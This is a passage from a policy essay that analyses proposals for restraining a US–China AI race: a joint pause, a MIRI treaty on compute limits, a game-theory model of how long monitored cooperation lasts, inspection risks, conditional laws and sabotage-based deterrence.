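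The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose within that time. The calculation is shaky because the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain, as they acknowledge in *Additional research for Plan A*.

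Compute would also accumulate during the pause, and Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the agreement collapsed, this could set off a much faster race than the one it had stopped. Someone who thinks that racing today would almost certainly kill everyone loses little by taking that risk. But if the danger is closer to 10%, and AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively at today's scale, signing could make matters much worse.

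Plan A's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, or each country's chips might stop working without regular permission from the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such valuable and exposed assets invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty attack after a false alarm. Unlike the weapons that nuclear deterrence depends on, these data centres would be designed not to survive a first strike.

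Friedman's main objection is political. China would gain American methods and time to catch up, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as containment. Inspections to check that each country is keeping its promises cannot settle which one should be ahead. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Friedman quotes the group's own estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

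### A treaty that stops large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a longer and stricter halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. Their draft bans training with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, completed by January 2025, used about 4 × 10^24, so the limit would rule out repeating that run. California's law starts at 10^26, a hundred times the proposed limit.

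People could keep using existing models. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement. Members would track chips, restrict some AI research, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They would also sanction countries that refused to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, because they expect a pause by the two leading countries alone to last only until the next developer catches up, probably in a couple of years.

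The draft limits research because better methods would make its compute limits useless. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in between 13 months and a little over four years, and the draft doesn't monitor models at that level. The council could lower the limits, but it would have to watch many more groups of chips, including smaller ones.

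Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse. An American government that disagrees with them about the danger has little reason to sign, and they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist.

### How long could a pause hold?

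A country that agreed to pause would keep asking whether it could still respond in time if the other cheated. Gan makes that the centre of a game between a leader and a follower. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. In his example each country values the outcomes as follows:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it alone advances and the other doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
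- 0.6 if it alone waits

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that monitoring would produce m findings a month, on average, about a country that was cheating, and that a cheat needs w months to catch up. The chance of catching it in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that inspectors catch ends up in an open race, worth 1.0, because the other country restarts. One that they miss gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

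2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which means that mw must be at least 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring at a price both will pay can deter cheating only if a cheat would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

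At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months, so 0.032 findings a month are enough for deterrence. They cost 0.86, well below the gain of 1.5. If monitoring cost twice as much, the same protection would cost 1.72, which is more than the gain, and both countries would refuse even on the first day, when deterrence costs least.

Deterrence then becomes harder, because both countries keep adding chips while their models don't improve. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7 months. Gan's agreement reaches its limit in month 18.9.

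| Terms | Shortest catch-up time at which both still cooperate | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with checks | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's analysis, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so each country gains more from keeping the agreement and will pay more for monitoring. The figure for cheaper monitoring means something different from the others, because Gan's pause lasts 36 months and after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

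A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer than a pause by the leader alone. In Gan's calibration, the worldwide chance of catastrophe is 27% if both countries pause for a year and 29% if the leader pauses alone. A two-year joint pause lowers the chance to 7%, but the leader could not pause that long alone without being overtaken. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level.

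Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so the dates illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions about a real treaty. Some of his assumptions are generous. At the start, monitoring deters cheating even though it would catch only 32% of cheats in time, because the calculation uses average payoffs. A government that wanted no more than a 10% chance of an undetected breakout would need six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 for a gain of 1.5. If the other country needed two months to restart its research, cooperation would end in month 10.9.

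Gan's example is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because the cheating country uses its whole normal research programme and its hidden compute grows with everything else. If inspectors had located 98.5% of the chips, a secret programme would be tiny and slow. His timeline therefore fits an agreement with weak chip counts, or one that a country breaks openly, better than it fits Plan A working as intended.

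Similarity between the countries also leaves each side less time to respond to a breakout. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so at Gan's main monitoring cost the two states could not start an agreement. Plan A would let Chinese companies approach the frontier, which may win Beijing's consent but also shorten the time each side has to respond.

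The agreement depends on the threat to restart the race if the other state cheats, and fear of AI can even undermine that threat. If a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's wider scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the other state cheating. Monitoring then deters nobody until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

### What inspectors would learn

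Gan counts the money spent on monitoring, but inspections also carry security risks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state. They found this problem in the Cold War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in Iraq after 1991. When monitoring can't do both, rivals may fail to agree even if both want fewer weapons.

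A list of data centres could also be used to choose targets, and a computer that re-runs a laboratory's jobs holds the laboratory's code and possibly its customers' messages. Engineers could restrict what leaves that computer, but this would protect models much better than ideas. If data could leak at no more than 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to escape, while a page of text describing a new training method would take less than half a minute.

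The United States, as the leader, has more technical secrets to lose, while Beijing may worry more about exposing military sites and Party decisions. Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a laboratory show that it had followed a rule without disclosing its model. Today such proofs take vastly more computing than the work they certify, so inspectors could ask for them only on tiny samples. Plan A would avoid part of the problem by publishing the research, but that would give up the American lead.

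### What one state could do alone

Patell and Guest look for ways to reassure a rival without a treaty. Their measures would back up a promise not to threaten the rival's survival and would not slow development. Reassurance matters because a rival that expects to be crushed has little reason to hold back and may even consider attacking first.

Visible sacrifices are weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because an aggressive government would gladly make the same sacrifices to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its promise would work better, because losing it would reduce the gain from breaking the promise. But the deposit would have to be worth more than global dominance, and no such deposit exists.

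Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, and designing chips that prevent certain dangerous abilities. The first is feasible now but easy to reverse, and the chip technology may take several years. Beijing would still have to confirm that the models it knew about followed the rules and that Washington had no others. They think layers of such measures could help if China is merely unsure about American intentions, but would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States was about to dominate it.

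### Laws that wait for the rival

A legislature could also pass a law that limits training only once the rival adopts a similar limit. In the prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and mutual racing 2, China could no longer get 5 if it knew that American limits would start and stop with its own. It would get 4 by holding back and 2 by racing.

Congress has passed something like this before. Its 1992 law halting American nuclear tests banned all tests after 30 September 1996 unless another state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which released the United States from the ban, but it did not test in response. The European Union made a conditional offer on climate, promising to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It kept the 20% target because it judged that they hadn't.

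A conditional limit on AI would need someone to certify that the rival had a similar rule and enforced it. Governments could use seismic stations to check compliance with limits on nuclear tests. For AI, an American president would have to judge Chinese enforcement with the unfinished tools described above, while companies that disliked the limit lobbied against certification. A conditional law also has no effect until China meets the condition, so it suits costly limits on training better than safety reports or audits, which are worth having whatever China does.

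None of the three state laws on frontier AI contains such a condition. Kokotajlo now prefers the opposite order, in which the United States regulates first and then invites China to match it. He expects China to slow too, because less would spill over from the United States. His approach would show sooner how Beijing responds, but it exposes the United States if he has overestimated the spillover. A law could limit that exposure by expiring on a fixed date unless China had followed.

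### Deterrence by sabotage

In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with measures as severe as strikes on data centres, so neither state would try. They think that the United States and China are already in roughly this position, and that governments should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

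Deterrence is attractive because each state relies on its own power to hurt the other instead of the other's honesty, but each still needs to see what the other is doing. An outsider can spot a huge data centre, but might not notice that the models inside had begun to improve themselves quickly. If recursive self-improvement took only a few months, a government could discover the danger too late or attack a harmless project.

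Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A developer can keep copies of its models in many places and spread its training over several sites, some of them underground. A state might have to attack repeatedly, and each attack would risk war.

That risk makes the threat hard to believe. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power over a danger that many officials still regard as speculative. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about whether states would take such preventive action, with Hendrycks and his colleagues among the more confident that they would. Barnett thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies might also be worried enough to enforce a limit abroad. But a leader who is not worried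 about AI would see little reason to risk a war over it, so their threats would not deter anyone.

### Is the chance to agree closing?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. There are more chips in more places, training methods are becoming more efficient, and companies are trying to automate their own research. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors also have to watch the computers that could run it, which far outnumber those that could train it.

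Barnett separates changes that governments could undo from those they probably couldn't. A state that refuses inspections may later accept them, and engineers can repair a defeated monitoring system. Nobody can make people forget an efficient training method or recall a model that thousands have downloaded. He doesn't know where the point of no return lies, and he expects no clear warning before it.

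Waiting has some advantages too. Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten introduction, says the monitoring technology for Plan A could be ready in one to two years, and a treaty signed before then would rest on weaker checks. Governments might also take the danger more seriously after another accident. However, monitoring has to keep up with progress in training, and the range Barnett cites, 3 to 60 times a year, leaves it very unclear how much time there is.

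His recommendations would require less sacrifice than a pause. Governments should record where AI chips are, pay for monitoring equipment that a hostile state can't defeat, and require companies to report dangerous abilities. He also wants to keep chip production in few hands by restricting exports of chip-making machines. That last step could make monitoring harder, because American controls have already given Beijing reasons to build a separate chip industry, and Washington could count that industry's chips only with Chinese help. The other measures would let American companies continue at full speed, and Washington could start on them without waiting for Beijing.
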